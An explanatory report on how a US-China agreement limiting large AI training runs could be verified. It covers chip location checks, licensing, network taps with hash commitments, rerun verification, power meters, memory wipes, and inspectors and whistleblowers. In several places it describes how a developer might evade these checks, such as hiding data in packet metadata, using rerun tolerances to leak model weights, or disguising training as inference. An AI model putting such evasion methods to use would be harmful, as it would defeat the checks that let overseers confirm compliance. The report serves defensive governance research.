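A chip that can prove its identity can also prove roughly where it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which a landmark server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and converts the delay before the chip's reply into a distance.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes t milliseconds,

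distance ≤ 300t ÷ 2 = 150t km

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip 4 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip is at most 600 km away, and probably within 400 km, since light is about a third slower in optical fibre. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in China, although it could be in Malaysia.

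A cheat can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one could mean distance or just a congested network. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location. Some schemes get a closer estimate by using past data on how long messages usually take, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that someone with unusually fast private fibre could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. A limit based on the speed of light is less precise but doesn't have this weakness. With either method, a cheat could take over a landmark server, or steal the chip's key and answer from a device close to the server.

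Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the best achievable accuracy as about 20 miles (32 km), a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two data centres in the same city. The method also fails when a chip is in a crate or disconnected from the network. Someone then has to investigate whether a chip that doesn't respond is broken, in storage or smuggled.

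Location checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They think the system could be working in about a year, while Scher and Thiergart had estimated two to four years. Engineers have already built a rudimentary prototype for the H100.

Nvidia also introduced a product that reports location, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, it monitors more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no start date. The trade publication Converge Digest notes that the tool's attestation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and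 Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a location check in which the chip could measure its own distance from a landmark and report only that it is inside a permitted area. A government that wants to keep the exact positions of its data centres secret might find this easier to accept than a check that reveals them.

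### Licences that run out

Offline licensing would stop a chip from working without permission, whereas attestation and location checks only produce evidence. The owner would get a licence, a signed file that allows one specific chip to run for a set time or perform a set number of operations. The chip would check the signature, count down, and slow or stop at the end unless the owner had loaded a new licence. A smuggled chip would therefore be useless once its licence expired. The owner could load the file from a memory stick, so the chip would never need to connect to the internet.

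Licences limit how much computing a country can do, but not how its developers divide it. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. With monthly licences, 10,000 of them can perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for two and a half runs at the limit in the earlier example. The licensor would still have to know whether the chips were working together on one model.

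Whoever issues the licences can also shut the chips down. Neither China nor the United States would want its chips to depend on the other's signature. Requiring both signatures would still let either government disable the other's chips by refusing to sign.

For AI chips, licensing is still a proposal. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. In November 2026 he was planning a bill for the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

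### A second processor to watch the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine all of these functions in one device. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, describe four parts:

- **A guarantee processor** sits beside the AI chip, checks how the chip is being used and signs claims about it. It can also enforce rules.
- **An interlock** connects this processor to the path that data takes in and out of the AI chip, so it does not have to trust what the other hardware reports.
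- **A tamper-resistant enclosure** surrounds both. If it detects a break-in, it erases the secret keys and disables the chip.
- **A secure update system** lets authorised people change the rules and fix security flaws after the chips have shipped.

Under the rule on large training runs, each guarantee processor could count the operations that its chip performs on a model. When chips exchange data during training, their guarantee processors could identify one another and add up their counts. As the total neared 10²⁵ FLOP, the processors would block further training until they received proof that the developer had declared the run and arranged monitoring. The other government would learn that the run complied without seeing the weights or the training data.

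With a device like this, a Verifier could answer all four of its questions except whether there are hidden chips, because the device could not find chips that lacked it. Scher and Thiergart think a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because a Verifier could trust the chip to follow the rules wherever it was.

Anyone who can update the rules can also remove them, so a treaty would have to specify who signs an update. Ammann and Dalrymple want the design to be open so that independent experts can look for hidden flaws and backdoors. Both governments would also need to confirm that the factory had built the published design, perhaps by taking apart a random sample of chips.

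The full device does not exist yet. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a prototype and demonstrate it in realistic conditions, after which industry would take over. In theory, software could do some of the device's job using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. Ammann and Dalrymple call such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

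### How long each kind of change takes

How soon a mechanism could ship depends on which part of the product has to change. The times in this table are rough estimates based on conversations with chip companies.

| What changes | Time needed | What it could add | Earliest Nvidia chips if work starts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Weeks, more realistically one to two months | Location checks, better signed reports | Rubin, and some chips already sold |
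| Circuit board | A few months for a small extra processor | Fingerprints of model weights | Later Rubin boards, then Feynman |
| Silicon die | More than two years | An interlock on the data path, better-protected keys | Later Feynman chips, from 2029 |

Rubin is the generation after Blackwell, and Nvidia expects to release the next one, Feynman, in 2028. A change to the die that began now would probably miss the first Feynman chips but could go into later batches, since factories make each generation for years. About a year passed between the release of Blackwell and the first models trained on it. If that gap stays the same, chips with new security features in the silicon would start to matter for frontier training around 2030.

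Some board changes are slow, such as altering the memory, which depends on parts in very short supply. Firmware is the fastest route, but it relies on the keys and protections already in the silicon. If an attacker can read the secret key out of the die, no update will fix that. The fast options are therefore best suited to catching smugglers and careless companies, and a state with a good laboratory might defeat them.

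### The chips that already exist

Even if every new chip had a mechanism from today, the old ones would remain. Suppose the world's total AI compute multiplies by g each year. After t years the total is gᵗ times what it is now, so today's chips hold this share of it:

1 ÷ gᵗ

If compute doubles every year, the share is 50% after one year, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. It falls faster if owners actually scrap their old chips.

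A 12.5% share may be manageable if the worry is that one country will secretly outbuild the other. But the old chips can do as much computing as before, and better algorithms will get more out of them. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example are only 0.05% of the frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for 45 groups of 10,000, whatever their share of world compute.

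Governments could retrofit old chips or replace them. A retrofit might be new firmware, a sealed enclosure around the server or a monitoring device on its cables. It is much cheaper than a new chip, but firmware can't add protection that the silicon lacks, and an enclosure is only as secure as its seals. Replacement gives the Verifier the newest security features, but replacing 20.2 million chips at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion, and inspectors would have to watch the old ones being destroyed.

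Replacing today's chips gets easier as production grows. If total compute doubles every year, the coming year's production will equal all the compute that exists now, so replacing it would take a full year's output. In three years, production would be eight times as high, and replacing the same chips would take about six and a half weeks. But this holds only if new chips have the mechanism from now on. If the mechanism arrives in two years, four times as much compute will lack it.

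Neither approach works for a chip that the Verifier doesn't know about. A smuggler will not install new firmware or hand in old hardware, so any scheme for chips already in use also needs a reliable record of who owns them.

### The Chip Security Act

No chip buyer is asking for treaty verification, but governments have another reason to pay for some of the same tools, which is to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Chip Security Act is meant to catch smugglers. The bill, which Foster cosponsors, was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

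The committee's version would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, companies' own statements (attestations) and location signals from the chip as options. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could satisfy the law without requiring anything new in the chips.

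Inspections alone are easier to fool. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly shipped the real servers and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. A replica could not have signed a reply to a landmark server. Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, which could give a smuggler time to prepare.

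Rehman, who has no legal training, also compares the bill's deadlines with those in the version of May 2025:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Rule on reporting tampering or possible diversion | 180 days | One year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Commerce must impose it if they are appropriate | Commerce may impose it, up to two years after the assessment |

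If the March deadlines became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030, if at all. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying publicly that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". It also points out that trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law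 takes effect, but that nobody can get that proof without deploying it.

Checks that show which country a chip is in already exist as an H100 prototype and a commercial product in use, so it is hard to call them infeasible. It is fairer to say they haven't been tested, at least against attackers with the resources of a state.

The bill's chances improved for reasons unrelated to verification research. In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other export measures to the annual defence bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes growing support in November, after a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate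 Banking Committee, backed the three measures. This was the first time he had signalled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's was the last approval negotiators needed to include them. As of 4 December Congress had not voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so Commerce could apparently still choose between the two.

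### What a treaty would gain from it

Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a way to test mechanisms that could later support international agreements. The two uses share several components, including protected identity keys, landmark servers and a registry of chips. Commerce would also gain experience with false alarms and attempts to cheat. Rehman notes that the March text allows Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip but does not require it. For a treaty, that registry might be more useful than the location signals, because it would help inspectors look for missing chips.

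But a Verifier who knows where a chip is still knows very little about how its owner uses it. A chip in a declared data centre in Beijing could pass every location check while being used to train a model ten times over the limit. Remote access weakens location checks even for export control, since a Chinese company can rent chips that are legally in Malaysia. The Commerce Department tried to address this separately in November, with new rules on remote access to chips in other countries.

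The Act would also cover only exports, so it would give Beijing no information about chips inside the United States and Washington none about chips that Chinese companies make for themselves. A mutual deal would need both kinds of information. Another of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The newest American chips in China would then mostly be smuggled, and their owners would have strong reason to keep them off the network.

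Beijing may also distrust any treaty mechanism that began as a way to enforce American export controls, and it has already denounced the three measures. Chinese engineers would probably need to help design and test a treaty version from the beginning.

The assessment of stronger mechanisms could be the most useful part of the Act for a treaty, if Commerce includes ways to prove how chips are used. Under the March text, the assessment could take two years, and Commerce would be free to ignore the results.

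## Checking devices outside the chip

A Verifier can also learn what a chip is doing from the outside, by checking the data on its cables, the power it draws and the contents of its memory. Off-chip mechanisms do this with separate devices, which engineers could add to existing data centres. Governments would not have to wait for new chip designs, which would probably not matter for frontier training until around 2030.

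Many researchers also favour devices outside the chip because neither government would have to trust a complicated chip. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, Cankaya advises the field to put much less effort into AI processors that two rival states could both trust. A factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuits and is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

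An optical splitter is much easier to inspect. It consists of glass fibres fused so that light entering one leaves through two, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. A network tap, which copies the data on a cable, also needs electronics, but only enough to record data without interpreting them. Mid-range programmable chips can do this at data-centre speeds, so each government could probably make its own on older production lines. Deutsche Börse has used 60 similar devices to record and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt.

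### From a cable to a verdict

The tap relies on cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. A hash can serve as one. With the widely used function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the original data can recompute the hash, but the only known way to get from the hash back to the data is to guess. (Guessing one word is easy, so a commitment to something short needs a secret random string added before hashing.)

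Suppose a developer hands over a hash of its records on Monday, and the Verifier asks to check those records on Friday. If the developer has changed a single letter since Monday, the records will not match the hash.

Cankaya's scheme applies this to everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers:

1. Engineers put taps on every cable that connects the servers to the outside world. Guards and sensors make sure that there is no other way in or out.
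2. Each tap hashes the passing data in small segments and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. A splitter gives the Prover a copy of whatever the tap sends, so the Prover can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The Prover keeps the original data and writes a declaration of what each segment contains, such as a particular model's answer to a user.
4. The Verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
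5. The Prover feeds the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers, along with the model and its settings. These computers check the data against the hashes and rerun the work.
6. If everything matches, the computers report only that the sample passed. Otherwise they report which hashes failed.

If the Prover cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, either the declaration was false or the equipment malfunctioned. Both sides keep the hashes, so the Verifier can recheck old records with better software later, and a cheating Prover would have to guess what that software will be able to detect.

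The Prover might hide messages in the technical details attached to each packet of data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes overwriting those details with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both numbers are revealed and the device combines them.

The cost of network taps depends on where they are placed. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre, where users' requests come in and answers go out, would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Taps on the links between chips would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% and would probably record only a random sample, because those links carry far more data. Edge taps do not stop a developer from training a secret model inside the building, but they make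 it hard to get the model out.

### How many samples are enough

If a fraction p of the segments is false and the Verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. The total number of segments hardly matters, so 300 checks work as well for a billion segments as for a million. The Verifier needs more checks to catch smaller frauds. If only 0.1% of segments are false, it needs about 3,000 for the same 95% chance.

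A developer with 100,000 H100s in a declared data centre might secretly use 1,000 of them for a 10²⁵ FLOP run and invent records to cover what those chips were doing. The run would take just under four months, and 1% of the records would be false. Ten checks a day would give a 95% chance of catching it within a month, with almost three-quarters of the run left. If the developer used 10,000 chips to finish in 12 days, 10% of the records would be false, and ten checks a day would give a 96% chance of catching it within three days. The inspector in the earlier example, who visited on one random day a month, had at most a 40% chance of catching a 12-day run.

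This assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If it detects only half of them and 1% of segments are false, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching the fraud, and the Verifier needs about 600 to get back to 95%.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If one honest segment in 200 fails its check because of a harmless fault, 300 checks of an honest developer have a 78% chance of producing at least one failure. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the Verifier treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. The two sides would need to measure the normal rate of failure beforehand and agree on how to investigate anything above it.

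### Why honest reruns can disagree

Rerunning a computation on AI chips can give a different answer, because the chips round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the sum to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still leave 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

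An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result. That order can depend on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is how many requests the chip is handling at once. These tiny differences sometimes change which token (a word or part of a word) a model picks next, which may then change the rest of the answer. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the batch size alone altered 0.3% to 0.6% of tokens in two of Meta's Llama models. If 0.5% of tokens changed, fewer than a quarter of honest 300-token answers would match perfectly when rerun.

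Karvonen and colleagues deal with this statistically. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so the Prover and Verifier agree on the random numbers in advance. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly, and most mismatches occur where two or three candidates were nearly tied. The method scores how far each token is from what the Verifier expected and averages the scores. Within 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly detect that a provider had swapped the model for a cheaper, compressed version. Checking an answer is also faster than generating it, because the Verifier can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one.

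The method still has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could use that tolerance to hide information in a model's answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

Removing the differences altogether would be better. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several families of models on ordinary, unmodified software. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when they used the same chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between chips. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while a model is running, so the developer would have to record just one extra number at each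 step.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so the Verifier would not need the same hardware as the Prover. It has reproduced a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model, which is small by today's standards. Nobody has yet optimised the program for speed. If the approach works on frontier models, a mismatch will be much stronger evidence of a false declaration.

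Zero-knowledge proofs could make rerunning unnecessary, and random sampling makes their long computing time less of an obstacle. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, the same chip could prove 300 samples in less than three days. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they do not yet reproduce the rounding of a real AI chip.

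### A neutral data centre, or three sets of computers

The computers that rerun the work need access to model weights, customers' data and sometimes training data. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues proposed housing them in a separate, neutral data centre. Everyone would have to be confident that this data centre could not leak the information, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Cankaya's draft tries to avoid the need for a computer that both sides trust. At least three small groups of computers would sit inside the Prover's data centre, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. They would use different hardware and software, so that a single flaw would be unlikely to affect all of them. Each would rerun the same work on the same data, and a result could leave only if they all agreed. If the Verifier had to use an AI chip that it did not trust,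 it could withhold the declared answer from the chip so that the chip could not copy it.

The nuclear field has a precedent in CIVET, a system that measured radiation from warheads and showed inspectors only whether a warhead had passed. But CIVET ran simple software on simple hardware, and rerunning a frontier model is far more complicated.

Keeping the rerunning computers in the Prover's building means that secret data never leave it, which should lower k, the harm from access. But every monitored data centre would need its own set, and guards would have to protect each set very carefully. A small leak from the Prover's servers may be tolerable, because a few bits are too few to carry away a useful model, but Cankaya thinks that even a few bits leaking from the rerunning computers to the Verifier could matter. One neutral site would be easier to guard, but the two governments would first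 have to agree on its location and on how to move the data there safely.

### Power meters

Reruns can show that the declared work is genuine, but not that the developer declared everything. The power meters that Baker and colleagues propose could reveal undeclared work.

Power use can also indicate what type of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models not used to develop it. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights.

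The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A detector hardened against such disguises, but not trained on the one being tested, caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four.

That is a strong result for one chip in a laboratory, but in a working data centre a 3% error rate would mislabel more than 500 of the 17,280 five-second recordings each chip would produce a day. The Verifier could look for patterns over hours instead, but the errors will not average out if one kind of harmless work always looks like training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five loads that were not training, including inference requests arriving in a regular rhythm. All three of its detection rules misclassified each load as training in at least 97% of recordings.

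Power data are therefore better for deciding where to look than for proving a violation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that such coarse measurements may still suit international deals because they reveal fewer commercial secrets. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), from November, uses power data to check declarations, so the Verifier would compare the current with a specific claim instead of identifying the work from scratch.

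### Proving that memory is empty

A developer training a model in secret has to store it somewhere. If the Verifier could make the developer erase all the memory in its servers and prove that it had done so, the developer would lose its training progress unless it had stored a copy elsewhere.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how this could work. The Verifier sends a random starting value, and the Prover's machines use it to calculate enough random-looking numbers to fill their memory. The Verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them or fetch them from another device. By the same sampling formula, if a cheating Prover left 1% of the memory unfilled, 300 requests would have about a 95% chance of detecting it.

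Researchers first developed such methods for small, cheap devices, and *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reported the first experimental tests. Amodo also started with a small device, wiping more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. It then measured how fast a server with H200 chips could do the calculations. From those speeds, it estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without the disks and about 24 hours with them. The disk in Amodo's test had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full wipe.

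All the memory has to be full at the same time, or a cheater could move the model from one device to another during the wipe. The machine needs some untouched memory to run, though Amodo thinks engineers could keep this below one gigabyte.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, so that developers could not move newly trained versions of a model to the servers that run it. Amodo's method is much too slow for that. At current speeds it would be more useful for occasional resets, such as when monitoring of a data centre begins.

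### The pilots of 2026

Two companies are now trying to combine these parts on real hardware. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is building a rerunning system on a rack of H200s, using network taps and the statistical method of Karvonen and colleagues. Amodo gives no results for the complete system. A working version would show that the parts fit together and how much they slow the servers down, but not that the system can withstand a hostile government.

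The startup Lucid Computing concentrates on attacks. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first set-up with two servers of eight H100s each and three claims to test, including where the chips are running. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, writes the test plan, and Lucid does not see it beforehand. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the results are published even if the system fails.

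Those rules make the testbed more informative than a demonstration by a company that wants its product to succeed. Lucid's account of the design contains no results yet, and 16 chips are far fewer than the 10,000 in the earlier example. As with cavity decoupling, opponents of a treaty would find published failures less useful if the red team also estimated what each attack would cost.

Lucid Computing also offers researchers free space in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish what they find. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* says that the site has one cabinet so far and that Lucid does not guarantee any AI chips.

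The tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, but they assumed that everyone would trust the device. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of the tap in a few months.

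### What engineers still have to solve

The AViD report says that many of these approaches are not yet ready to deploy at scale. Several problems remain even if the pilots succeed:

- Taps are useless if data can get round them. Electronics can leak information through radio waves and power lines, so data centres would need shielding, filters or jamming that manufacturers can produce cheaply and in large numbers. Cankaya thinks that limiting leaks to a trickle is realistic and that stopping them completely is not.
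- Splitting a beam of light weakens it, and nobody has established whether the fastest links between chips can spare the light. Many links inside a rack are copper, which an optical splitter can't copy. Cankaya expects devices for copper to need at least a year before manufacturing could start.
- The Prover controls the building. Engineers need safe ways to install the Verifier's devices, supply them with power and replace them when they break, and for the foreseeable future guards or cameras would have to watch them.
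- A device could fail on purpose to send a signal, since even a fault can carry one bit of information. The two governments would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

Most of this work checks inference, which is the hardest problem for a limit on training runs. In principle, the Verifier could check training in a similar way. The developer would save copies of the model as it trained, and the Verifier would pick a stretch between two copies and rerun it. But the chips in a large run constantly exchange data, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or copy the traffic on its fastest internal links. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues for cryptographic proofs instead.

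Checking inference helps indirectly, because chips that are running a declared model have little capacity left for secret training. But developers also improve models by having them generate many practice answers and learn from the best, and generating those answers is itself inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that existing prototypes leave enough slack for developers to work around them. It suggests requiring proof of how more than 95% of a data centre's computing is used, so that developers could secretly use no more than 5% for practice answers. In the 100,000-chip data centre, 5% would still be 5,000 chips, which could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a little over three weeks if used for ordinary training instead.

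## Inspectors, institutions and joint experiments

Taps, power meters and sealed computers are little use without people to install them, guard them and decide what a failed check means. To police the rule on large training runs, the United States and China would need at least:

- inspectors who know how a frontier data centre works and how someone might cheat in one
- written procedures for what inspectors may open, copy and take away
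- laws in both countries that let them into the buildings
- a protected way for staff to report violations
- a body that receives the evidence, and a process for settling disputes about it

Some of this can happen quickly. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access less than five weeks after Amodei promised it in September 2026, but that required only an agreement between one willing company and one nonprofit. Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Inspection procedures probably fall between the two, since Britain's practice inspections for the chemical weapons treaty took about two years.

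Governments could borrow their first inspectors from AI evaluators and nuclear inspectorates, but a permanent staff would be harder to recruit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that the number of people relevant to frontier AI development is in the thousands or tens of thousands, and AI companies want to hire them too.

Scher suggests that inspectors gain entry through international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections go further because the host cannot refuse them, but no member has ever requested one.

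### People who might talk

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms, of which whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are among the easiest to start. They are possible because many people know about any large AI project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Builders, suppliers and officials would also know about some violations.

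The sampling formula for network taps also applies to people who might report a violation. If everyone who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a project of 287 people has a 94% chance of exposure, and a project of 20 people has an 18% chance. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal people and watch all of them. AI also makes small teams more capable, so a secret project could need fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. A government could remove that behaviour, but the person who removed it would then know about the violation and could report it.

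A whistleblower in a closely watched company cannot safely use email, so Baker and colleagues propose meetings in person:

1. The Prover regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby office that the Verifier guards. Every visit lasts equally long, so the Prover cannot tell who reported something.
2. Each employee reads the employer's declarations about their own work on a computer that the Prover supplies. Representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen.
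3. The Verifier takes a hash of the declarations, to confirm that the employee saw the same ones the Verifier received.
4. The employee can report anything false, within limits that both governments have agreed. Handing over models, data or code is not allowed.

Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Scher's model for this is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In a case between rival states, asylum for the whistleblower's family might matter more than money.

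All of this can be done with existing technology, but each government would have to send its AI engineers to private meetings with officials of its main rival. Counterintelligence officers in both countries would see those meetings as a chance to recruit spies.

Interviews can also catch people who do not intend to reveal anything. Scher's list includes research into better lie detection, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse it. Interviewers could focus on rare specialists. A state that wanted to break the protections in its own chips would probably need hardware security researchers, and one academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students.

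National intelligence agencies have often told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about violations that its inspectors had missed. Third countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has its own reasons to watch closely. But an agency may be unable to show others its evidence without exposing its source.

These methods matter most for rules that can hardly be checked with devices. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. A colleague might mention a project that small, which no satellite or power meter will detect.

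### Settling doubtful findings

Much of what inspectors find will be suspicious without proving anything. Baker and colleagues list five responses, from mildest to harshest:

1. Ask for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both sides.
2. Examine the suspicious site or team more closely, for example by checking more random samples.
3. Use methods that the agreement normally rules out, up to reading the developer's code.
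4. Demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation.
5. Apply part of a penalty, so that a cheat cannot build a large violation out of many ambiguous ones.

The first three steps would have to fit into roughly a week to stop a 12-day training run, which is faster than most diplomatic commissions work. Shutting down a large commercial data centre over a false alarm would also be very expensive, and the two governments would need to agree in advance how much evidence justifies a shutdown.

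Inspectors also need a body to report to. *Research Restriction Verification*, an article from a draft treaty that would ban some AI research, would have them report to an Executive Council. Each country would also create its own agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. In a two-country deal, a council would probably deadlock over any serious accusation. It might be most useful for establishing facts that both governments accept, leaving each to decide how to respond.

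### What carries over from nuclear inspections

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge whether a country's nuclear programme is peaceful. For each one, Krawec considered how hard an AI version would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it and whether it could start within a year. Many of the agency's tools rely on measuring nuclear material, but several do not. Three examples show the range:

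| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of news, scientific papers, company announcements and other open sources | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| A scheme for states to report more than they have to | Extra reports by AI companies on incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium |
| An itemised list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

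The database scores well because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It would also take little work to run. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day keeping it accurate. The hardware list scores badly because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

These ratings measure how easily someone could start. The tools' order of usefulness for a US-China deal is nearly the reverse. The framework of Baker and colleagues begins with confidential declarations of who owns which chips, which the lowest-rated tool would provide. The obstacle is more legal and political than technical, since companies presumably know what hardware they have bought. A government could draft the declaration form, test it on its own data centres and have it ready.

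Krawec also recommends combining sources as the IAEA does. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors measure and what others have published or passed on, so a false declaration has to match both the measurements and the outside information to go undetected.

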